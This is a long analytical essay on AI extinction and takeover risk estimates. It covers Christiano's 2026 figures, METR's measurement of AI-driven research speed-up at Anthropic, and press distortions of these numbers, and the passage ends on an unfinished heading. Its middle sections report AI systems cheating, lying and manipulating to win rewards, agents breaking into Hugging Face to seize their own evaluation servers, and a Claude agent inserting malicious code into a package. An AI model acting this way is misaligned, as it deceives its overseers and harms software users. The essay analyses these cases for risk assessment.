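According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but it sounds like a safety alarm to people outside. Axios compares the estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison preserves Hubinger's distinction between present and future systems. But Boeing's engineers would base their number on test results and crash records, which is Gold's point.

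Harford is more concerned with what the numbers are for. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to define a measurable event, set a deadline and wait, but waiting is of little use when the event is human extinction. Harford suspects that many predictions are small talk or a way to get attention, and that the extinction estimate distracts people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. He cites a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, knowing the exact risk from AI would not show which measures reduce it.

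However, words can mislead more than numbers. In a May 2026 lecture, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned of a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone (NDTV, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*). Listeners could take that to mean one in a million or one in two. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. He was including outcomes other than extinction, but a reader could easily take this for a gloomier forecast than Hubinger's. Verbal scales work when someone defines them, as the IPCC does, but AI researchers share no such scale.

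Gold's complaint about borrowed authority also applies to warnings that don't include a number. If Hubinger had written only that AI could kill everyone, newspapers would still have quoted him as an expert. More experience wouldn't settle the matter either, since Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives a similar figure with no better data.

Numbers can also show what people disagree about. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that colleagues who dismiss the risk from AI usually don't make clear whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% needs a different reply from someone who puts it at 10% but opposes any action.

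Leaving out the number makes a risk easier to ignore. If a danger has no stated probability, an official using the break-even rule to weigh it against a known cost has to guess one or leave the danger out, which treats its probability as zero. A rough estimate is more useful if readers know how rough it is. Hinton explains at length that his estimate is rough. Hubinger indicated this with the word "personally", which PBS and the Los Angeles Times' summary left out.

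### A mathematician works through the arguments

Timothy Gowers (2026), a mathematician and Fields medallist, describes his attempt to examine the reasoning behind such estimates from outside the field in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, a blog post of 16 October. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted although he was no expert and had always worried more about climate change.

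He sorts the arguments into layers, starting with the objections that occur to a newcomer, then the usual replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Gowers's main argument then was that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill people. He now thinks that his objections at the time belonged to the first layer, and that anyone who dismisses the risk on such grounds should at least know the replies.

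Gowers writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but readers can check his reasoning step by step, which they can't do with ">10%". He comes from outside the field, but people and books from within it led him into the subject. Tsimerman was already very worried, and another mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave Gowers the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that shaped his essay. He may therefore have met the best arguments for worry more often than the best ones against it.

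He is frank about why he had avoided the question. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He had in effect set himself a threshold for action, and the effort it would demand gave him a reason not to form an estimate. Companies have a similar motive when a finding about their own model would oblige them to pay for safeguards or delay a release.

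Gowers also writes that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, this is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the reduction is 0.01 percentage points, and the expected number is about 820,000.

### Surveys that asked different questions

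Estimates from groups cover an even wider range, partly because the groups answered different questions. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not mention AI. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The organisers had invited people who work on such risks, so high estimates are unsurprising.

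A much larger survey in autumn 2023 covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They estimated the probability that AI would lead to extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. Their mean estimate was about 14%, according to Sizzltek's *P(doom)*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry. The median may well be lower, and the survey predates the AI break-ins of 2026.

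The lowest figures come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford reports its estimates that AI will kill roughly a billion people, about a tenth of the world's population.

| Who answered | Date | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
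| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI leads to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | Mean about 14% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | Reported September 2026 | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | Reported September 2026 | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | By 2050 | Under 5% |

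Some of these estimates can be compared despite their different definitions, because an event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Anyone who accepts AIRO's figure for 2050 must therefore put Hubinger's event below 5%, less than half of his lower bound. The different definitions can't explain this gap, which reflects a real disagreement about AI.

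The summit's 25% covers the rest of the century and includes outcomes that people survive, so it is compatible with Hubinger's estimate but also with a 0.1% chance of extinction in the next decade. The AI researchers' 14% is harder to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate, because if 10 percentage points of it were for extinction by 2036, only 4 would remain for later extinction and all forms of disempowerment.

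AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which is useful because observers can check those forecasts within a few years. However, a system that predicts small accidents well may still be wrong about an unprecedented one. AIRO's forecasters also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Causes other than AI must account for at least 3.5 percentage points of that, which gives some support to Harford's complaint about neglected risks.

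Estimates can be much higher when the event is defined more broadly. Scribner shows a chart from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts surveyed gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if companies continue on their current path. That is more than 40 times AIRO's figure for 2030, presumably because "catastrophic harm" includes events that kill far fewer than a billion people.

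The difference between takeover and extinction matters just as much. In a discussion of the summit survey, one AI safety researcher gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years and mostly agreed with a colleague who thinks about a quarter of takeovers would end in literal extinction. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction, slightly below Hubinger's lower bound, although 35% sounds far more alarming. The colleague also allowed 300 years for extinction to follow, so the chance of it within the decade would be lower still. Paul Christiano's figures from the same month are also for takeover, so they need the same adjustment before they can be compared with Hubinger's 10%.

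## Paul Christiano's estimates of AI takeover in September and November 2026

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In a statement on X, he warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. His September statement included no numerical estimates, but he gave some in November, when he delivered three public lectures in Toronto and was interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

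### The figures and their conditions

Christiano had already put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, according to a summary of his post on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The same year, he told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead, as stiripesurse.ro's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine* reported. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only takeovers that kill many or most people. *Paul Christiano*, Patel's 2023 interview with him, gives his probability of very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

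The November figures come from the opening lecture by Christiano and from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the interview published on 16 November.

| Date | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover | No date | None | 22% |
| 2023 | AI takeover with many or most people dead | No date | None | 10–20% |
| 2023 | Very powerful AI | By 2030; by 2040 | None | 15%; 40% |
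| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None | "Meaningful risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | None | "High risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | No date | Developers take the fastest and easiest path | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | No precautions that significantly slow development | "Significantly more" than 10% |
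| November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

These are estimates of takeover, not extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would consider a takeover the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as one researcher in the summit discussion assumed, a 10% chance of takeover would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction. Hubinger's estimate was higher but covers ten years.

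The largest documented change since 2023 concerns timing. Applying Christiano's 22% to the 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 gives a takeover risk of about 3.3% by that year. This is a rough figure, because a world that gets such AI early has had less time to prepare. He now sees about three times that risk in a single year. He also says that much of the three-year risk comes after the first year. If half of it does, his three-year estimate is around 20%, and by the p/q limit a forecaster at 3.3% has at most a one-in-six chance of ever reaching that. In an interview passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano calls misjudging the speed the most obvious way he has been wrong and says this was already true a year earlier.

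### How large the autumn revision was

The change between September and November is harder to measure. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* and Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* both quote the September statement extensively, but neither quotes a percentage. Suppose "meaningful risk" meant 4% within one year and 15% within three. Raising the one-year estimate from 4% to 10% would then take a Bayes factor of 2.7. A discovery that people would make in 80% of the worlds heading for a takeover within the year, and in 30% of the others, would provide that much evidence.

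Christiano's November wording is also compatible with no revision at all. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" compares orders of magnitude. On that scale, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is their geometric mean, about 3.2%, so someone at 4% could truthfully have said the same thing in September. The halfway point between 10% and 100% is about 32%, so someone at 30% could also have said it, and moving from 4% to 30% takes a Bayes factor of about 10. Anyone who reports that his estimate rose by a specific multiple in the autumn is therefore adding precision he did not supply.

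Comparing a three-year figure of 15% with the "coin flip" would be a worse mistake. The apparent rise from 15% to 50% implies a Bayes factor of 5.7, but the 50% holds only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano hopes the real probability is much lower because he does not expect them to do that. If he gave the fastest path a one-in-five chance, and put the risk at 50% on that path and 6.25% on all the others, his overall estimate would be

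0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 15%.

He could therefore hold both figures on the same day.

### From automated research to a takeover

Christiano's argument starts with AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In September he said this loop might overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though the evidence was uncertain. If AI fully automated the research, the field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than it has since the invention of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. According to Mint, he mentioned OpenAI's prediction that AI could be capable of this within 18 months, and gave his own estimate as several months to several years.

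Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and Christiano argues that this produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. A system much better than people at almost everything could secure its score by taking control of whoever assigns it. He told Patel that if a rapid acceleration leads to superintelligence, humans are "quite likely" to lose control along the way.

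The three figures for the next year are consistent if only superintelligence could take over within a year and "quite likely" means 60%. With no slowdown, the risk is then one third of 60%, or 20%, which matches "significantly more" than 10%. If there is an even chance that developers slow down enough to remove the first-year risk, the overall estimate is 10%.

On these assumptions, the steps after superintelligence arrives multiply to 30% (a 50% chance of no effective slowdown, times 60%). A forecaster who raised the chance of superintelligence within a year from 13% to 33%, and changed nothing else, would raise the takeover estimate from 4% to 10%. Evidence about the speed of research can therefore produce the whole revision without any new evidence about whether people can control superintelligence.

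### Mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in

Christiano said two things had changed his views substantially in the two months before the interview. One was how well AI systems now perform on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Much of this evidence is public. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) describes the largest batch, from 6 October. Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

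The papers are strong evidence of AI's capability in a field where software can check the answers. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research, as it has already started automating mathematics. But AI researchers must also run expensive experiments and decide which ones are worth running, and a proof checker can't verify those decisions. The mathematical results are not evidence of what the systems would do with power, or whether people could stop them.

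Christiano argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, because they ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. But he says the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report by Antena 3, mentions a second example from his lecture, a British government test in which a Claude agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software package.

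Mowshowitz accepts Christiano's account of how such an incident could escalate, but lists several ways it could end better. An agent that has secured its reward might have no reason to control anything further. It might also hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. He suspects that many people doubt such an incident would escalate, so the break-in will have little effect on their views.

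The break-in can't explain a rise since September, because it happened in July and Christiano was already citing recent incidents when he joined the board.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The other update came only days before the interview. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk wrote it, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. The team saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

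METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

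The result depends on which models and methods one includes. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

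METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would still be 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI assistance.

Employees reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and poor framing.

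Even if the employees are right, a twelvefold gain on some tasks can leave the company only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the other 45% takes as long as before. All the work together then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast as before. Christiano's scenario of nine years of algorithmic progress in six months requires about 18 times the historical pace. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to take over at least 94% of the work to reach that pace.

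The open question is therefore whether AI can take over the rest. Staff told METR that AI contributes to the research mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

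METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning capability threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

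### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

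Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to replicate it and so increase the danger that worries METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding how much each cause contributed, which readers need to know to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

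Anthropic and METR both have interests that could affect their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. METR still departed from Anthropic's account, finding that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

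Anyone could download the measured positions of the asteroid 2024 YR4 and recompute the probability of an impact, but an outsider who tries to reproduce METR's result from released models alone may not see the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the public models fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The data that rule out this explanation belong to one company, and METR has published no comparable study of OpenAI, on whose board Christiano sits. Outsiders should probably revise their estimates less than METR's staff did, because they have to allow for mistakes they cannot check for.

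### Whether people had already heard the news

Mowshowitz objects from the opposite direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI (recursive self-improvement) in 2027*, he writes that he made only minor changes in response to the findings because he had made the major ones earlier. People inside the companies had been saying for months that things looked grim, and METR's hidden data was consistent with this. In his commentary on the interview, he calls the report "the null METR report", the one a reader should have expected. He thinks those who revised sharply were probably right to do so but must have made a mistake before.

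Mowshowitz's objection is a version of Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating. If a forecaster was sure that METR would confirm a doubling, the confirmation should not have changed her estimate. But some informed people were not sure. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz did not expect them to be surprised, but they had good reason to be. Employees of a company about to sell shares are not neutral witnesses to its progress, and an outside team that sees the internal data can confirm what they say.

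How much the estimate should rise depends on how likely such a result seemed if no takeover was coming. If the result had an 80% probability given a takeover within the year and a 30% probability otherwise, an estimate of 4% should rise to 10%. If the second probability was 60%, because the company's own publications had already pointed to a doubling, the estimate should rise only to 5.3%. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier and later published one of 1.7. METR's 1.9 uses the same index with newer models added, so treating the three figures as separate confirmations counts much of the same evidence three times.

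Mowshowitz thinks a quick path to self-improving AI is likely to end very badly, and he does not consider Christiano's estimate too high. He disagrees with Christiano mainly about when people should have noticed.

### Sceptics of rapid self-improvement

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers disagree about the first step of the argument. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

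From late November 2026, Erdil's 20% before 2029 is roughly 10% a year at a constant rate, and Kokotajlo's lower bound of 50% is roughly 28% a year. Christiano's one third is close to Kokotajlo's lower bound and about three times Erdil's figure. These comparisons are loose, because Christiano's estimate assumes that development does not slow and the definitions differ. If Erdil's 10% replaces the one third and the later steps still multiply to 30%, the risk of takeover within a year is 3%. Erdil, a prominent sceptic of fast timelines, would then be near the border between "more like 1%" and "more like 10%". He might go lower, since the two men also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Both agreed that society needs a workable plan whichever estimate is right.

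*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses another doubt, raised by a reader called Jim, who uses AI all day at work and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness. In his interview with Christiano, he also asked why revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled.

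These observations are weak evidence against METR's finding, because the acceleration is clearest in models that no customer has used. They are more relevant to how far the finding can be extrapolated. The index measures tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how well its result carries over to messier work. If models improve quickly only on tasks that a computer can grade, AI research could depend on human judgement for longer than Christiano fears.

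Antena 3 cites the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. His view is compatible with Christiano's estimates, which are about AI takeover.

Christiano acknowledges that no model or class of past cases yields his numbers, which is the most basic objection to them. There is some evidence for the earlier steps. METR's study constrains estimates of the pace of research, and the mathematical results constrain estimates of what models can do. But the 60% used above for losing control is only an illustrative reading of "quite likely", and no experiment has measured that probability. If 20% is a better reading, the one-year estimate falls from 10% to about 3%.

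### What he asks developers to do

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep those algorithms secure. This includes algorithms for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. According to Constantin, Christiano claims that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their algorithmic work. Christiano expects that fixing security would take at least a few months, and possibly six to 12.

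He worries that a company may later find that its models are dangerous and want to stop, but a rival that has stolen the models or the methods could carry on. The company would then lose its lead without making anyone safer, so good security helps keep a later slowdown possible. His third lecture adds transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He also told Patel that it is an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or 12 months away. He admits that few people share his view on a pause, though he thinks one would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed.

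In September he said the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", but he did not say what level that was, and his proposals don't include a threshold for action. One can still test the proposals at different probabilities of takeover. Suppose a takeover would kill half of humanity, or 4.1 billion people, and value each life at $12 million, as in the pandemic calculation. If a year without algorithmic progress cost $1 trillion, it would have to save about 83,000 lives in expectation to justify its cost. At a 1% risk of takeover, removing 0.2% of that risk would save that many.

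Money therefore hardly matters at any of the probabilities under discussion. Any new danger that a measure creates matters more. A pause might let a less careful developer catch up, and powers to slow AI might give one government too much control. The costs and new dangers in the table are invented, and each danger is given as the percentage points it adds to the risk of an equally bad outcome.

| Measure | Cost | New danger | Share of takeover risk it must remove at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
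|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security | $50 billion | None | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| Preparing to slow down later | $50 billion | 0.05 points | About 5% | About 0.5% | About 0.1% |
| Stopping algorithmic work for a year | $1 trillion | 0.5 points | About 50% | About 5% | About 1% |

Better security is worthwhile in all three columns. It would also protect the companies from ordinary theft, and Christiano thinks the present weakness is bad for American national security regardless of the takeover risk. Preparing to slow down is also worthwhile in all three columns if it removes a twentieth of the risk. Only the case for a pause depends heavily on the estimate. A pause has to remove half the risk to offset the danger it adds if the estimate is 1%, but only a twentieth if it is 10%.

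Christiano's 10% already allows for the chance that developers slow down, so the break-even rule for a slowdown should instead use the risk without one, which he puts "significantly" above 10%. The one-year horizon, on the other hand, overstates the benefit of a pause. If companies stopped for 12 months and then resumed with the same security and training methods, the risk for the first year would fall almost to zero, but the later risk would be about as large as before. To reduce that later risk, the pause has to produce improvements, such as the security work or better methods of control, and the share in the table should refer to the risk over the whole period.

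Mowshowitz doubts that the security part is fully achievable. He thinks a model that runs in commercial data centres across much of the world can't be protected from a determined state, but sees at least some chance of protecting models that stay inside the company. He also thinks people worry far too much that rivals would overtake the leading American companies during a pause. If he is right, the 0.5 points in the table are too high and the pause passes at a lower probability.

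### How the press used his numbers

Constantin's article quotes Christiano accurately, with the conditional figures beside the main one, but its headline gives the takeover risk for next year as "about 10%". This reads as a point estimate, but Christiano was only saying that the risk is closer to 10% than to 1% on a logarithmic scale. Readers of the headline will assume he has ruled out 4% and 25%, although both are consistent with what he said.

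The "coin flip" estimate lost its condition more gradually. Christiano's estimate assumed that AI would be built as quickly and easily as possible. Robert Wiblin, introducing the lectures, first described the risk as "perhaps as high as 50%" without significant additional precautions. By the end of the same sentence he spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", as though that were the current risk. Mowshowitz kept the condition but changed the event from a takeover to things ending disastrously.

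*Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться*, a Ukrainian report on 24tv.ua that credits the website Futurism, states that Christiano sees about a 20% chance that within a year people will be killed, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. That is twice the figure he gave Patel for the same period. The 20% may come from another source, or from a reporter's attempt to turn his words into a number. The headline says that we could be dead or enslaved within a year and omits the probability.

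Antena 3 told readers in its headline that they will most likely die in an accident caused by AI, and wrote in its first sentence that many people will most likely die that way in the near future. Christiano had said that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room will die. The most likely cause of death can still be quite improbable. If heart disease would otherwise kill 25% of the audience and no other cause would kill more, an AI accident becomes the most likely cause once its probability passes 20%, because heart disease would then kill at most a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 20%. Christiano also gave no date in that sentence, so it covers the rest of his listeners' lives.

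Press coverage had changed the September statement in a similar way. Semafor put "human extinction warning" in its headline and named Christiano as a supporter, although he had warned of a loss of control in which "most people could die". Mint's headline was closer to his words, but its article called him a "safety official" at OpenAI. He sits on the foundation's board, and in November he told both audiences that he was speaking for himself.

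### What a quiet 2027 would show

The one-year estimate runs until November 2027. A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence that Christiano was wrong, though many people will probably conclude that he was. Such a year has a 90% chance of happening if the risk is 10% and a 99% chance if the risk is 1%, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. If both risks stayed constant, it would take about 24 such years to favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten.

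Whether superintelligence arrives within a year would be a better test. Christiano gives it a one-third chance, and Erdil's forecast implies 10%. A year without it would therefore favour Erdil by a factor of about 1.3 (90% against 67%), while its arrival would favour Christiano by a factor of about 3.3. Neither result would count if companies slowed down substantially, because Christiano's estimate assumes that they don't. The American estimate for Kherson also went untested, because Russian troops withdrew first.

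Measurements of the pace of research could provide more evidence, and sooner. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. METR could also repeat its study. If AI still only doubles the pace of progress in October 2027, the loop that Christiano's short timeline depends on will not have accelerated for a year. If the factor has risen to five or ten, there would be little sense in waiting for a takeover to confirm his estimate.

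## How much a decision depends on the number: collider safety, economic growth and the timing of AI

Paul Christiano wants AI companies to pause part of their work, but he has not said how low the risk of an AI takeover must be before they may resume. In the 1940s, the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly decided not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million.

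### Compton's three in a million

Scientists at Los Alamos had considered whether an atomic explosion could start a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere or the oceans. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces Compton's figure to an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in American Weekly in March 1959. In her account, calculations put the chance slightly below three in a million, so the tests went ahead.

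Kent cites no other source for the figure, and it does not appear in the Los Alamos analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues. They argued from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect an unlimited chain reaction, but they conceded that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work. They gave no probability of disaster and no result from which anyone could derive one.

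In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about Compton's number through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, though it made him look willing to risk destroying the world, and Kent infers that he did give the number. The interview is therefore fair evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, though poor evidence of the actual risk.

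About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day. If only expected deaths matter, the tests had to shorten a war of that intensity by just six hours or so to justify Compton's limit. If the people who would never be born also count, the limit is much too high.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that very powerful AI escapes human control. The name is unfortunate, because nobody seems to have calculated Compton's own number. Konopinski's group had well-tested laws of physics, but AI companies have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. A published figure would still let outsiders see and criticise a company's assumptions.

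### Expected deaths behind a small probability

A similar question came up in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a negatively charged lump of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Such a lump might fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature.

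Cosmic rays produce similar collisions when they strike the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years. Busza and colleagues used this fact to derive upper bounds on the risk, but the bounds depended on their assumptions about how strangelets form. Dar and colleagues instead used the observed rate of exploding stars. Their main bound, which they called "safe and stringent", was a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, over the collider's ten-year life.

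Kent multiplied these bounds by the six billion people then alive, which turns one in 50 million into 120 expected deaths. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allows 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism they removed the phrase. They also refined the calculation, which lowered their weakest bound to one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

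Kent later suggested how the mistake might have arisen. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving them would be e^−10,000, or practically zero. But if the collider has only a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of survival is e^−1, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe but not a risk of one in 10,000.

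Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and with a one in 50 million risk per run, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

Kent judges whether 120 expected deaths are acceptable by asking whether a government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He thinks it clearly would not, and guesses that most people would set the limit below ten. Aversion to risk would make the limit stricter. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But some such multiplication is needed to distinguish a one-in-50-million chance of killing one person from the same chance of killing everyone.

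The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. He criticises people who said that the bound alone was reassuring. Busza and colleagues later maintained that the theoretical arguments were good enough to justify the experiment, and Kent's criticism does not settle whether they were right.

### From radiation rules to a limit of 10⁻¹⁵

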